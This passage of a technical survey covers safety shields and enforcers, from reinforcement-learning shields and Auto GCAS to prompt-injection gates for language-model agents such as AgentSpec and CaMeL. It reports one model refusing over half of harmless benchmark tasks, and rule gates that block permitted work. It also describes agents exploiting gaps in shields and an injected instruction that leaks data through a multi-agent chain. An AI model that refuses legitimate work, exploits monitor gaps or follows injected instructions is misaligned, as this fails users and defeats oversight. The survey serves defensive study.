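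The method has no formal guarantee. With pushes twice as strong as in training, the critic wrongly classed 8% of unsafe episodes as safe on flat ground. On uneven ground, which it had not trained on, it missed 17.6%. A rival fall predictor missed 16.8% on flat ground and 24.8% on uneven ground. These figures may be unreliable, because such low error rates are hard to reconcile with the critic's reported overall accuracy of only about 60%. Robots with the filter still completed more runs under strong pushes than robots with no filter or with one that looked only one step ahead.

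The correction formula is also questionable because, all else being equal, it changes an action less when the five networks disagree, which tends to happen in unfamiliar situations. The pessimistic weighting partly offsets this. The tests used random pushes and random errors in the robot's actions, so they measure how often a robot encounters the critic's mistakes by chance, but not what an agent would do if one of those mistakes earned reward.

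### Exploiting an error or stumbling on it

Tracking reward alongside the number of violations during training can help show whether an agent exploits a shield's errors or merely stumbles on them, which the number alone cannot show. An agent that exploits an error should earn more as its violations increase. In Road Runner, the early spikes in deaths came when the reward was low, so Saunders and colleagues concluded that the agent was not dying to gain points. An agent that exploits an error should also tend to repeat the same kind of violation, as the Road Runner agent did in its corner.

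Another test is to stop the agent's learning and see whether the behaviour continues. The trained Pong agent still attempted forbidden moves about 0.012 times per episode. The rate fell to 0.003 when the researchers turned learning off, and to zero when they also made the agent always choose its most likely action. Making it choose that way with learning still on did not help, as the rate was 0.079. The attempts therefore resulted mainly from forgetting. As the agent kept learning, its probability of choosing a forbidden move varied between about one in a billion and 0.3. A learned exploit should continue after learning stops, because it is part of the policy.

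The most direct test would be to remove the reward that follows a violation, leave the shield unchanged and continue training. Violations should then become rarer if the agent was exploiting the shield, but continue at about the same rate if they were accidents. Researchers could also compare the share of unsafe proposals that the shield misses for this agent with the share for an agent that never trained against that shield. A higher share for the first agent would mean that its behaviour had moved towards the shield's weak points, though that can also happen by chance when an agent enters unfamiliar situations.

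The totals from the later experiments don't distinguish accidental violations from exploits that raised the agent's score. In Assault, the shielded agent scored higher than the unshielded one and committed fewer violations, so it probably did not depend on a large exploit. But any of its 8,579 remaining violations could have been accidents or part of a smaller exploit.

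## Experiments with shields built on incomplete or wrong models

A shield computed exactly from a model has none of a trained network's errors, but it inherits any errors in the model, and an agent can learn to exploit those too.

### A car that is faster than its model

Suppose the designers of the toy car's shield believe the car's top speed is 2, but the real car can reach 3. In the shield's model, accelerating at speed 2 has no effect. The agent accelerates at *d* = 5 and speed 2, then brakes twice.

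| Action | Shield's model | Real car |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | *d* = 3, speed 2 | *d* = 2, speed 3 |
| Brake | *d* = 2, speed 1 | *d* = 0, speed 2 |
| Brake | *d* = 2, speed 0 | *d* = −1, crash |

The shield allows the agent to accelerate because the predicted state leaves room to stop. After that first action, the real car can no longer stop in time. The algorithm computed the safe region correctly for its model, but the modeled car is slower than the real one.

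The shield makes this mistake at *d* = 3, 4 and 5. Closer to the wall, it blocks accelerating at speed 2 anyway. Further away, the real car can still stop after accelerating, but if the shield reads speed 3 as speed 2, it may let the car drive on for too long.

An agent that never accelerates at speed 2 will never expose the error, so even a million test runs with it would produce no crashes. An agent rewarded for speed will soon accelerate at speed 2. If the penalty for crashing is large enough, that agent may eventually learn to brake in time by itself, but only through crashes that the shield was supposed to prevent.

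A model monitor, like the one in Fulton and Platzer's 2018 design, would detect the error as soon as the car covered three cells in one step. At *d* = 5, that would be too late. If the agent first accelerated at *d* = 10, the car would be at *d* = 7 and could still stop if the system braked, but the 2018 design would not force it to brake.

### Robust shields

Sometimes the designers know which outcomes are possible but not how likely they are. On the icy road from the first section, each attempt to brake fails with probability 0.1. Suppose the designers don't know this number and test the brake ten times. With probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, they see no failures and estimate the failure rate as zero. A shield built on this estimate lets the car reach *d* = 2 at speed 2, where the true risk of a crash is 0.109, above the limit of 0.05.

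A robust shield replaces the estimate with an interval and assumes the worst value in it. After ten tests without a failure, a standard 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from 0 to 0.31. The shield therefore keeps the car out of that state. It also keeps the car from reaching *d* = 1 at speed 1, where the true risk is only 0.01, because the probability of two failures in a row could be as high as 0.31², or about 0.1. If 10 out of 100 tests fail, the interval shrinks to between 0.05 and 0.18. The worst-case risk at *d* = 1 and speed 1 is then about 0.03, so the shield allows that state.

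Hamel-De le Court and colleagues apply this idea to whole decision processes. For each state *s* and action *a*, they collect samples and form the set 𝒫(*s*, *a*) of all probability distributions over next states that fit the intervals. The lowest risk that the agent can guarantee then satisfies

β(*s*) = min over *a* of max over μ in 𝒫(*s*, *a*) of E_μ β(*s*′),

with β = 1 in forbidden states. The agent chooses the action, and an imagined adversary chooses the distribution μ. The shield uses β to decide how the agent may spend its violation budget.

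They prove that this shield is sound, meaning that every policy it allows meets the risk limit whatever the adversary chooses. They also prove that it is as permissive as possible for those sets, because it allows every policy that is safe against all the adversary's choices. If the computed β is slightly too high, the second result holds only approximately.

The proof of permissiveness also requires that the history of the shield's model determine the full history of the environment. The paper's version of Pac-Man meets this condition because, although the shield's model leaves out the coins, Pac-Man's path determines which ones remain.

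Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested four shields in two versions each of Pac-Man, a grid world with bombs and a media-streaming task. One shield used the true transition probabilities, one used point estimates, and two were robust. One robust shield was given a correct list of possible transitions, and the other was given only a minimum probability for any transition that exists. They took between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and action, and trained each agent with three random seeds. The ghost was allowed to catch Pac-Man in at most 5% of runs, or 50% in the version where Pac-Man sometimes slips.

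With small and moderate numbers of samples, the shield with point estimates often exceeded the limit on violations of the specification, although its agents often earned high rewards. The robust shields stayed within the limit. Their agents earned less at first, but with more samples came close to the reward of agents whose shield used the true probabilities. With very few samples, the intervals were sometimes so wide that no robust shield could meet the limit, as in the slippery version of Pac-Man.

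This method needs a simulator. The shield's model for Pac-Man has 4,624 states, so taking 20,000 samples per state requires about 92 million samples for each action, including actions that lead straight to the ghost. Intervals also do not help with the toy car, whose model lacks states with speed 3. Sampling can reveal unexpected transitions only between states in the model, so the designers would first have to add the missing states.

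### Acting safely under several models

Designers who are unsure which model is right can give the shield more than one. Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, start with a set of models, each with its own safety proof. The agent may take an action only if it is safe in all of them. After each step, the system discards any model whose predictions don't match what happened.

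Suppose the toy car's shield has two models, one with a top speed of 2 and the other with a top speed of 3. At *d* = 5 and speed 2, it blocks accelerating because the action is unsafe in the second model. At *d* = 10 it allows the same action because both predicted results are safe: *d* = 8 at speed 2 and *d* = 7 at speed 3. Either result rules out one of the models, so the car learns its top speed without being in danger.

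Fulton and Platzer prove that the system never enters an unsafe state if one of the models is accurate and there is always an action that is safe in all the remaining models. No observation contradicts the accurate model, so it stays in the set, and every action has to be safe in it. A second version of the algorithm favors safe actions whose results would rule out a model, because discarding a model may allow the agent more actions.

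The designers produce the set by modifying an initial model and its proof together. For example, they can add noise to the equations of motion or replace a stationary obstacle with one that moves in a circle.

In one test, a car with adaptive cruise control follows another car, and an unknown factor multiplies its acceleration. The factor changes between episodes but not within them. Over 1,000 training episodes, the new method had no crashes, compared with 204 for the 2018 method, and earned much more reward.

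That result depends on the correct factor being in the set. If the toy car could reach speed 4, a shield with only the two models above would fail in the same way as before. At *d* = 8 and speed 3, it would predict that accelerating leads to *d* = 5 at speed 3, which is safe. The car would instead be at *d* = 4 and speed 4, where it needs at least 6 cells to stop.

### Shields that learn during training

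The robust shields above need all their data before training starts, whereas Brorholt and colleagues collect data while the agent learns. Their system starts with the set of possible transitions and estimates the probabilities from the agent's experience.

Estimating risk from limited data creates a conflict between safety and exploration. Suppose an action's estimated risk is between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A robust shield uses the upper value and blocks the action, so the agent collects no more data about it and the interval never shrinks. An optimistic shield uses the lower value and allows the action, though its true risk may exceed the limit.

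Brorholt and colleagues keep the robust shield but let the agent ignore it in 5% of steps, when it picks a random action from all those available. When they restricted these random choices to actions the shield allowed, the agent failed to find better routes in two of the five test environments. Letting the agent ignore the shield means it is not fully protected during training, but in most of the environments the adaptive shield led to about as many violations as a shield that used the true probabilities.

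A robust shield did not always produce a safer final policy. In an aircraft collision-avoidance task, the agent found an imperfect route early and used it often, so the estimates for that route became precise. Unexplored routes looked worse because their estimates remained uncertain. The shield therefore kept the agent on the familiar route, even if a safer one existed.

More frequent updates did not reliably help either. Updating every 250 episodes instead of every 2,000 raised the share of runs with an unsafe final aircraft policy from 7.0% to 12.9%. In a task near a gravity well, the same change lowered the share from 8.2% to zero, but average reward also fell, from 12.92 to −2.32.

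Repeated updates can also weaken the statistical guarantee. Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, estimate a safe region from data and prove that, with high confidence, the estimate is not too large. The proof covers a region fixed in advance and uses independent data for each stage of the calculation. If designers use the same data to choose a region and to check it, they may choose one that looks safe only by chance. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore describe their online version as a practical template, which needs a further check before the guarantee applies.

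Designers can handle one kind of missing information by assuming the worst. A robot in an unknown building can't see obstacles beyond the range of its sensors. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) treats everything beyond that range as forbidden, so the robot must always be able to stay within the area it can see. As the robot moves, the system looks for a shield that fits the new surroundings and switches to it once the robot's current state is safe under it.

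To change the shield quickly, they compute one shield for each possible obstacle in advance. During the run, they combine the shields for the obstacles in view, keep only the actions that all of them allow, and remove states with no action left. This took from a fraction of a second to a few seconds per step, and was up to five times faster than computing a new shield from scratch. The robot never hit an obstacle. However, the guarantee covers stationary obstacles, and an obstacle that moved quickly into view would need a different model.

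### Repairing a false assumption

Georgescu's adaptive shields repair the specification when one of its assumptions about the environment fails. In one test, a pump in a mine has to run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, because running it then could cause an explosion. The original specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. In the test they do, and no action satisfies both rules.

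The system pauses the agent, and a program that learns logical rules from examples weakens the assumption until it fits the observations. The two rules still conflict, so the program also weakens one of them, which now requires the pump to run at high water only if there is no methane.

Agents with a fixed shield that enforced both rules succeeded in all training runs but in none of the test runs, where the assumption failed. Agents with the adaptive shield succeeded in all training and test runs and earned a similar reward. Success means satisfying the repaired rules, so a run in which the water stays high during a methane leak still counts. That is probably the right priority, but it was generated by the program, and a person should check such a priority before relying on it.

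The other test uses the submarine game Seaquest. The shield's model assumes that oxygen falls at a constant rate, but in the test it falls twice as fast below a certain level. The success rate of fixed shields dropped from 100% in training to 1% or less. Agents with the adaptive shield never ran out of oxygen and scored 58.8 on average, compared with 75.6 for agents whose shield had the correct oxygen model from the start. Two methods that discourage violations without a shield also kept the submarine safe but scored only about 20.

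A repair can come too late, because the system detects a false assumption only after something has contradicted it. In Seaquest, the submarine still had enough oxygen to reach the surface at that point. But if the toy car first reaches speed 3 at *d* = 2, no repaired shield can prevent the crash, and the program could make the specification achievable again only by dropping the rule against crashing.

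### Errors in perception

A neural network that interprets camera images of the road sometimes makes mistakes. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) handles these mistakes by having the network output a set of possible states. A statistical method called conformal prediction makes the set large enough to contain the true state with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The shield allows an action only if it is safe in every state in the set.

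The 95% is an average over the kinds of situation in the calibration data. Scarbro and Mangal (2026) point out in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* that this average may no longer hold when the control policy changes, because a different policy visits different states. An agent that keeps learning can therefore invalidate the guarantee just by spending more time where the network is unreliable.

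Scarbro and Mangal instead estimate the network's error rates separately for each true state. These rates do not depend on how often the agent visits the state. Since the estimates come from limited data, they use intervals, as in a robust shield. The shield tracks which probabilities of being in each state are consistent with everything it has observed. It allows an action only if the probability that the action is safe is at least β in all of these cases. (This β is a threshold, not the risk bound of the robust shields.)

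Their worked example has two states, which could stand for a clear road and a blocked road. Before the next image, the probability *b* that the road is clear lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The network reports "clear" with a probability *w*₁ between 0.7 and 0.9 if the road is clear, and *w*₂ between 0.2 and 0.4 if it is blocked. After a report of "clear", the new probability is

*b*·*w*₁ / (*b*·*w*₁ + (1 − *b*)·*w*₂).

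Its value ranges from 0.28/0.52, or about 0.54, to about 0.87. With β = 0.6, the shield stops the car. A shield that used the middle of each interval would calculate about 0.73 and let the car drive on.

Computing the exact range is infeasible over many steps, so Scarbro and Mangal calculated a slightly larger range certain to contain it. They tested this shield on a model of an aircraft that uses a camera to follow the centre line of a taxiway. A run fails if the aircraft strays too far from the line or points too far off course within 20 steps, and gets stuck if the shield blocks every action. The table shows the results from 200 runs, with each shield set to the threshold that gave it the fewest failures.

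| Shield | Random error rates: failed / stuck | Worst error rates found: failed / stuck |
|---|---|---|
| Full range of probabilities | 25.5% / 21.5% | 27.0% / 34.5% |
| Sample of the range | 26.5% / 26.5% | 34.5% / 22.0% |
| Point estimates | 35.5% / 15.5% | 37.5% / 14.0% |

The error rates in both columns lie within the intervals. For the right-hand column, Scarbro and Mangal searched for the rates that caused the most failures with that agent and shield. The full range gave the best protection, but the aircraft still failed in about a quarter of runs. This is consistent with their safety theorem, which in this model guarantees safety with a probability of at least β to the power of the number of steps. With β = 0.95, the highest value they tried, the guaranteed probability over 20 steps is only 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

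The shield of Carr and colleagues allows only actions that are safe in every state the agent might be in. Here, the network confuses so many states that the shield found no safe region and blocked nearly all runs at the start.

In a separate comparison with different perception data, the conformal shield failed less often than the full-range shield (12.5% of runs against 32%) but got stuck more often (85.5% against 46%). When Scarbro and Mangal chose the settings that gave the most safe runs, the conformal shield completed 25% of runs safely and the point-estimate shield completed 38%. The conformal shield failed in most of its remaining runs.

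The choice of shield matters more when each observation reveals less about the state. In a task where a cart had to balance a pole, the observations almost identified the state, and the agent completed about 97% to 99% of runs safely with every shield. In a grid world with 50 states and only three possible observations, the full-range shield reduced the failure rate to 6%, compared with 16% with point estimates, but it left the agent stuck in 80% of runs.

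The agents in these tests earned reward for staying safe, so they had no reason to seek out states that the network misread. The search for the worst error rates shows what could happen in an unlucky environment, but not how an agent would act if misreadings increased its reward.

### Delayed observations

Delayed observations make a shield's information wrong in a predictable way. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) builds the longest possible delay into the safety game. The shield stores the actions taken since its latest observation, works out every state the system could now be in, and allows only actions that are safe in all of them.

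The experiments tested the method in the driving simulator CARLA, with a deliberately reckless driver and observations delayed by up to three steps of half a second each. In one scenario, pedestrians can move up to 1 metre per step in any direction. After three steps, a pedestrian may be 3 metres from the last observed position, so the shield brakes earlier. In the other scenario, two cars approach a crossing, and the shield has to account for anything the other car might do.

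The driver had no collisions in any of the tests. With longer delays, the shield intervened for longer and took longer to compute. In the pedestrian scenario, computing the shield took 0.8 seconds without a delay and 119 seconds with a delay of three steps.

CARLA's physics are more complicated than the shield's model, so this experiment also tests an inexact model. Cano Córdoba and colleagues made the model cautious by overestimating how fast cars accelerate and underestimating how well they brake. Rounding positions and speeds to a grid still caused occasional gaps. In the pedestrian scenario, the system sometimes entered states for which the shield had no safe action, although no violation followed.

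### Whether better agents find the gaps

These experiments test only indirectly whether a flawed shield becomes less safe as the agent behind it becomes more capable. They vary the shield, the data or the environment, and usually use one kind of agent. The Pong test in the previous section put different agents behind one fixed shield, but the shield's rule was so simple that there may have been no gap for the agents to find.

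The closest evidence comes from Brorholt and colleagues, who varied how many steps their shield looks ahead. A shield that looks too few steps ahead has a gap because it misses later dangers. In their crossroads task, the agent chooses between two 100-step roads, a safe one and a more rewarding one that may lead to an unsafe state. In the gravity task, the agent visits checkpoints that are each closer to the danger than the last. The table shows the average reward of the final policy and the share of its runs that were unsafe.

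| Steps ahead | Crossroads: reward (unsafe runs) | Gravity: reward (unsafe runs) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9.57 (40.1%) | 24.61 (47.1%) |
| 25 | 9.57 (40.1%) | 22.16 (21.5%) |
| 75 | 9.57 (40.1%) | 13.55 (6.9%) |
| 100 | 5.12 (0%) | 8.27 (4.0%) |
| 200 | 5.12 (0%) | 1.24 (1.5%) |

At the crossroads, the agent took the dangerous road whenever the shield's lookahead was 75 steps or fewer, presumably because most of the danger lies further along. Its results then matched those of an agent with no shield. In the gravity task, the agent lost reward as the gap gradually closed.

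Even a simple tabular Q-learner could use these gaps. It took the dangerous road because that road gave more reward. Finding a gap that requires a long and unlikely sequence of actions may take a more capable agent, but this experiment did not vary the agent's ability.

A direct test could use the toy car with the wrong top speed. Researchers would keep the shield fixed, reward the agents for speed, and compare how often agents of increasing ability crash. They would also need a control group that earns nothing for speed, because agents that explore more could reach speed 3 by accident.

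## Enforcers in use on aircraft and language-model agents

Nearly all the agents in the experiments so far acted in simulators. Engineers have also built shields for real aircraft and for AI agents that work on ordinary computers, usually calling them "enforcers", "gates" or "guardrails". The aircraft shield has been in service for years and guards a human pilot. The shields for AI agents are newer, and most of the evidence about them comes from benchmarks.

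### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulls a fighter aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground. It is meant to prevent accidents in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the terrain. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* page, these usually happen when strong acceleration makes a pilot lose consciousness or orientation, or when an overloaded pilot fixates on a target and doesn't notice the ground.

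The Air Force's research laboratory, AFRL, developed Auto GCAS with Lockheed Martin. According to AFRL, the system uses GPS and a digital terrain map, scans the terrain around the aircraft's current and projected positions, and starts a recovery at the last instant. It is therefore an implicit filter that switches to a backup controller, as other run time assurance systems do.

The filter has to predict both the current course and the escape manoeuvre. *GCAS details*, from the VAIL project of the US aviation regulator (FAA), explains how engineers model the manoeuvre. They fly it repeatedly, in simulation or in the air, with the same autopilot that would fly it in an emergency, and fit a model to the recorded paths. The system takes over too late if the model is too optimistic, and interrupts pilots who were in no danger if it is too pessimistic.

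A rough calculation shows why a fixed minimum height would not work. An aircraft pulling out of a dive follows approximately a circular arc, and it loses a height of

(*v*²/*a*) · (1 − cos γ),

where *v* is its speed, *a* its acceleration at right angles to the path, and γ the angle of the dive. Fighter Sweep, a military-aviation website, gives figures for one save. A student pilot passed 10,800 feet in a 55-degree dive at 613 knots while the instructor called for a recovery. Less than two seconds later, at 8,760 feet and 652 knots, Auto GCAS took over. If *a* is about four times gravity, pulling out at that speed and angle takes about 3,900 feet. At half the speed it would take about 1,000. A fixed limit of 4,000 feet would interrupt many harmless slow dives, and a limit of 1,000 feet would be far too low for this one.

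Waiting until the last instant also limits the system's interference with the pilot. Air Combat Command, which runs the Air Force's fighter fleet, requires the system to activate only when needed to prevent a collision with the ground. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) adds a "do no harm" principle, under which the recovery must not injure the pilot, damage the aircraft or make it uncontrollable.

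Taking over late makes the shield permissive, but how late it can wait depends on which manoeuvres it can predict. A filter that considers only a straight pull-up has to intervene before a high ridge even if the pilot could have turned away in time. The specification is also narrow, because a terrain map does not show other aircraft. Air Combat Command describes a second system for preventing collisions in the air and a plan to combine the two.

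### Saves and unwanted activations

AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* page credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin counts 12 saves and 13 pilots. The F-35 became the second fighter to get the system in 2019. Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) shows technicians maintaining F-16 units in March 2026.

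These counts depend on judging what would have happened without the system, which is easiest when the pilot could not have acted. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes a trainee from an allied country who lost consciousness under high acceleration in an F-16 before the system flew the recovery. Some other saves may be less certain, because a conscious pilot might have pulled up a moment later.

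There is also no control group, because the Air Force did not randomly assign F-16s to fly with or without the system. Comparing crash rates before and after its introduction would mix its effect with changes in training, missions and the number of aircraft flying. Pilots may also fly differently once they know the system is there.

A count of saves cannot show what share of crashes the system prevents without a count of the crashes it failed to prevent. Twelve saves would mean a 100% success rate with no failures, but 80% with three. According to AFRL's page, three quarters of F-16 fatalities come from flying a working aircraft into terrain, and the system can prevent 98% of these. The 98% is an estimate that the saves alone cannot confirm. In a release republished by DefenceTalk, the Air Force had projected that the system would save 14 aircraft and 10 people over the remaining life of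 the F-16. The record is broadly in line with that projection, but both come from organisations with an interest in the system's success.

Reporting is also selective, since news stories cover rescued pilots but usually not unneeded pull-ups. Unwanted activations have been measured for a related system that NASA developed, which also suits civil aircraft. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System* tested that system in more than 60,000 simulated conditions, where it prevented 98.5% of collisions. The paper then replayed more than 3,000 hours of recorded flights and found that the system would have activated without need in over 30% of more than 8,000 flights, especially near airports, where aircraft fly low on purpose. These results don't carry over to the F-16, whose system and missions are different, but they show that a system can protect very well and still intervene far too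 often, which a list of saves would not reveal.

### Flight tests with learned controllers

Auto GCAS guards a pilot, who has no reason to look for its weak points. A learned controller is more like the guarded agents in the earlier sections. NASA flew adaptive neural-network controllers from 2006 to 2008. According to *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026), that programme raised concerns that the controllers might behave unpredictably in unexpected flight conditions and after faults. The programme that followed in 2009 put more weight on verifying such controllers.

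With run time assurance, engineers don't have to verify the network itself. *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024) demonstrated a learned controller with a run time assurance filter on drones in a laboratory, as a stand-in for spacecraft inspection. The network did not learn further in the real world, so it could not adapt to the difference between the filter's model and the actual drones.

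*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (2022) describes a planned test, called Have Leash, on a full-scale aircraft. A neural network would command an autonomous aircraft to join a crewed one in formation, while a run time assurance system prevented collisions and kept the aircraft inside a permitted area. A safety pilot on board could take control at any time, and automatic limits would restrict the aircraft to part of its normal range of flight. The paper analyses the hazards of this design and reports no flights. These layers of protection make sense for a first test, but they would make the results harder to interpret. After an uneventful flight, the engineers would have to check the logs to find out whether the run time assurance system had intervened. If it never intervened, the flight would not have shown whether it works.

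### Rules that check each tool call

A language-model agent is a system in which a large language model (a neural network that generates text) calls tools, for example to send an email, make a payment or run a program. Each tool call is an action in the sense of the earlier sections, so a shield can check it before it takes effect. The main danger studied in this literature is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user.

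*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduces a small language for writing the rules of such a shield. Each rule has a trigger, one or more conditions and a response. One example rule is triggered by any money transfer, checks whether the recipient is outside the user's family and, if so, asks the user to confirm. Other rules stop the agent or carry out a predefined action instead. A rule can also have the language model reconsider, which gives the decision back to the component the rule was meant to constrain.

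The researchers tested hand-written rules on three kinds of agent. The first received 750 requests to run risky code, 30 in each of 25 categories, and wrote a program for 422 of them. The rules flagged 333 of these programs. The 58 programs in two of the categories didn't contain the flaw the rules were written to detect, and the rules flagged 91% of the rest. Of the 333 flagged programs, 58 were judged harmless in a human check, so about one alarm in six was false.

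In a household-robot test, the rules stopped every hazardous task, and the share of safe tasks that the robot completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. A simulated car obeyed the law in all eight scenarios where it had previously broken the law. Wang and colleagues wrote the rules with these hazards in mind, so the results show that the language can express rules against known hazards, but not how well the rules would work against unexpected ones.

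Joos and Pradel (2026), in *AgentBouncer*, tested AgentSpec rules by giving a software-engineering agent a tool described as validating a code change. The tool did validate the change, but it also deleted a system file that stores passwords. None of the rules matched the call, so the file was deleted. The same rules blocked seven harmless calls, including some that ran Python scripts or edited source code.

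A company's written policy can supply the rules instead. NOMOS (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) uses a language model once to turn such a policy into rules, which a simple program then enforces without a language model. The translation can introduce mistakes, which the program would enforce literally. For example, one candidate rule blocked every tool until the agent had identified the customer, including the two tools for identifying customers. NOMOS checks candidate rules for contradictions of this kind before using them. In an airline customer-service benchmark, it repaired or rejected 37% of the candidates.

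With the remaining rules, the share of the agent's database changes that broke the encoded airline policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6%. Under the same rules, a second agent based on the model Llama 3.3 completed 46.8% of its tasks, up from 22.8%. That improvement calls for caution because the second agent made only 28 changes in 250 runs, so at least 89 of its 117 successful runs changed nothing. The benchmark contains many requests that the agent should refuse, and a gate that blocks changes helps with those.

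### Fixing the plan before reading the data

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design that protects against prompt injection by separating planning from reading. One language model sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A second model reads emails, web pages and other untrusted material, but it has no tools and can only extract information. A program called the interpreter runs the plan, stores the extracted information in the plan's variables, and records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks those records against a set of policies.

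Suppose a user asks an agent to send a colleague, Julie, a summary of job applicants, and an attacker has hidden an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outside address. The plan is to query the database, summarise the result and message Julie. The hidden instruction can distort the summary, but it can't add an email step, because the first model wrote the plan without seeing the instruction.

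This protection can fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested this example with three agents, each using CaMeL. The first agent put the summary into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated this as a trusted instruction from its user, so its plan included the attacker's email. The researchers fixed this by giving agents separate channels for instructions and data, and by keeping anything that comes from a tool out of the instruction channel.

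Because the plan exists before the agent acts, a program can also check it as a whole. Nikolaou and colleagues convert each plan into a finite-state machine and test it against rules about the entire run, such as a rule that any security ticket the agent opens must eventually be resolved or escalated. A monitor that checks one call at a time cannot enforce this kind of rule, called a liveness property. Their checker caught all seven unsafe plans they wrote for the test, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. If a plan fails, the checker returns the sequence of steps that breaks the rule, which the planning model can use to write a better plan.

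### What enforcers cost in completed tasks

Peters-Gill and colleagues measured CaMeL's drawbacks on two benchmarks, one with 112 industrial maintenance tasks and the other with 97 office tasks, such as handling email, payments and travel bookings. They also ran the office benchmark with 949 injected attacks per model. Each cell gives three percentages, for no enforcer, CaMeL on each agent, and the two-channel version.

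| Model | Industrial tasks completed | Office tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4 / 67.0 / 67.9 | 69.1 / 53.6 / 52.6 | 1.5 / 0 / 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5 / 82.1 / 79.5 | 86.6 / 73.2 / 66.0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2 / 64.3 / 48.2 | 78.4 / 38.1 / 24.7 | 36.1 / 0.5 / 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9 / 55.4 / 50.9 | 76.3 / 42.3 / 26.8 | 24.6 / 0.4 / 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 64.3 / 20.5 / 26.8 | 27.8 / 13.4 / 7.2 | 2.1 / 0 / 0 |

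Fable 5 declined more than half of the harmless office tasks, possibly because the benchmark looks like a security test. On the tasks it did not decline, its success rate fell only from 91.1% to 84.4%.

Most of the lost tasks failed because the agent had to fix its plan before it knew every step it would need. Sometimes an agent learns only from a tool's answer that it needs another step, and by then it can't add one. Better planners anticipate more of these cases. The two strongest models lost less overall, although Fable 5 lost more industrial tasks under ordinary CaMeL than GPT-4.1 did.

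The two-channel version lowered GPT-5.5's score on the office tasks by about 21 points and prevented no attacks, because none had succeeded without it. It could still be useful, since Peters-Gill and colleagues point out that attackers who adapt their methods have had some success against every leading model in a large public competition. But a company that uses such a model with the enforcer accepts lower performance every day, and a fixed set of attacks may not show how much protection it gains.

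These experiments used CaMeL without any policies, so they measure only the effect of fixing the plan. Adding policies causes more failures. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with policies on 97 harmless tasks, using the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5, and it completed 49. In 22 cases the plan did not achieve what the user wanted, and in at least 17 the policies blocked the task.

Yu and colleagues found that the cost of a rule-based gate depends heavily on the kind of work the agent does. Their figures are for an agent based on Gemma 4, an open-weight model with 26 billion parameters.

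| Kind of work | Harmless tasks completed: no gate → gate | Attacks that succeeded: no gate → gate |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 75.0% → 70.0% | 10.0% → 3.6% |
| Banking | 79.2% → 70.8% | 46.5% → 0% |
| Email, calendar and files | 87.5% → 65.0% | 7.3% → 0% |
| Team messaging | 90.5% → 14.3% | 70.5% → 0% |

The central rule allows the agent to act only on people, addresses and pages that the user named. In banking, it also allows payees from the account's history. Users who want to pay someone usually name the recipient. In team messaging, users ask for things like a summary of an article that a colleague posted, so the agent has to follow a link that it found in a message. An injected instruction also sends the agent to a link that it found in something it read, and the rule treats both links the same way.

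In the terms used earlier for reward, the loss in team messaging is a caution cost, because the gate blocks harmless actions. A more capable model cannot recover it, just as more training could not help the agents behind Yang and Yoshida's strict shield. Much of CaMeL's loss is closer to a training shortfall, since better planning reduces it.

After refusing an action, a vehicle's shield must substitute another at once, but an office agent can usually pause and try something else. *SecureClaw* (2026) compared agents that could continue after a refusal with agents that could not. Letting agents continue raised task completion by 16 points on one benchmark and 27 on another, without increasing the number of successful attacks.

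### Time added

Checking a simple rule takes almost no time compared with running a language model. NOMOS takes about 3 microseconds per decision. AgentSpec takes 1 to 3 milliseconds, while its agents take 10 to 25 seconds per task. SecureClaw's policy check takes about 15 milliseconds, or about 150 milliseconds in a version that distributes the check.

Enforcers that call a language model are much slower. *ToolFence* (2026) timed several defences on 200 tasks. An unguarded agent took 6.3 seconds on average, while CaMeL took 81.7 seconds because it repeatedly generates code. *AttriGuard* (2026) also found that CaMeL was 10 to 100 times slower than using no defence. ToolFence took 10.3 seconds. It compares each tool call with a prepared outline of the task and uses a language model only if the call doesn't match.

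### Why the guarantee is harder to state in software

A few numbers describe an aircraft's position and motion, its controls limit what it can do next, and the forbidden event is hitting mapped terrain. These three advantages, which software agents lack, let engineers write down the model and the specification, even if they can't make either perfect.

An agent that can run code has an open-ended set of actions, because it can write a new program or install a new tool. Rules that list dangerous actions will therefore miss some. When Wang and colleagues had a language model write AgentSpec rules, the rule against deleting important configuration files matched only files like those in its examples. Rules that list permitted actions are safer, but they block any harmless action their author didn't foresee. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) attributes most of the task failures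 caused by such enforcers to incomplete policies.

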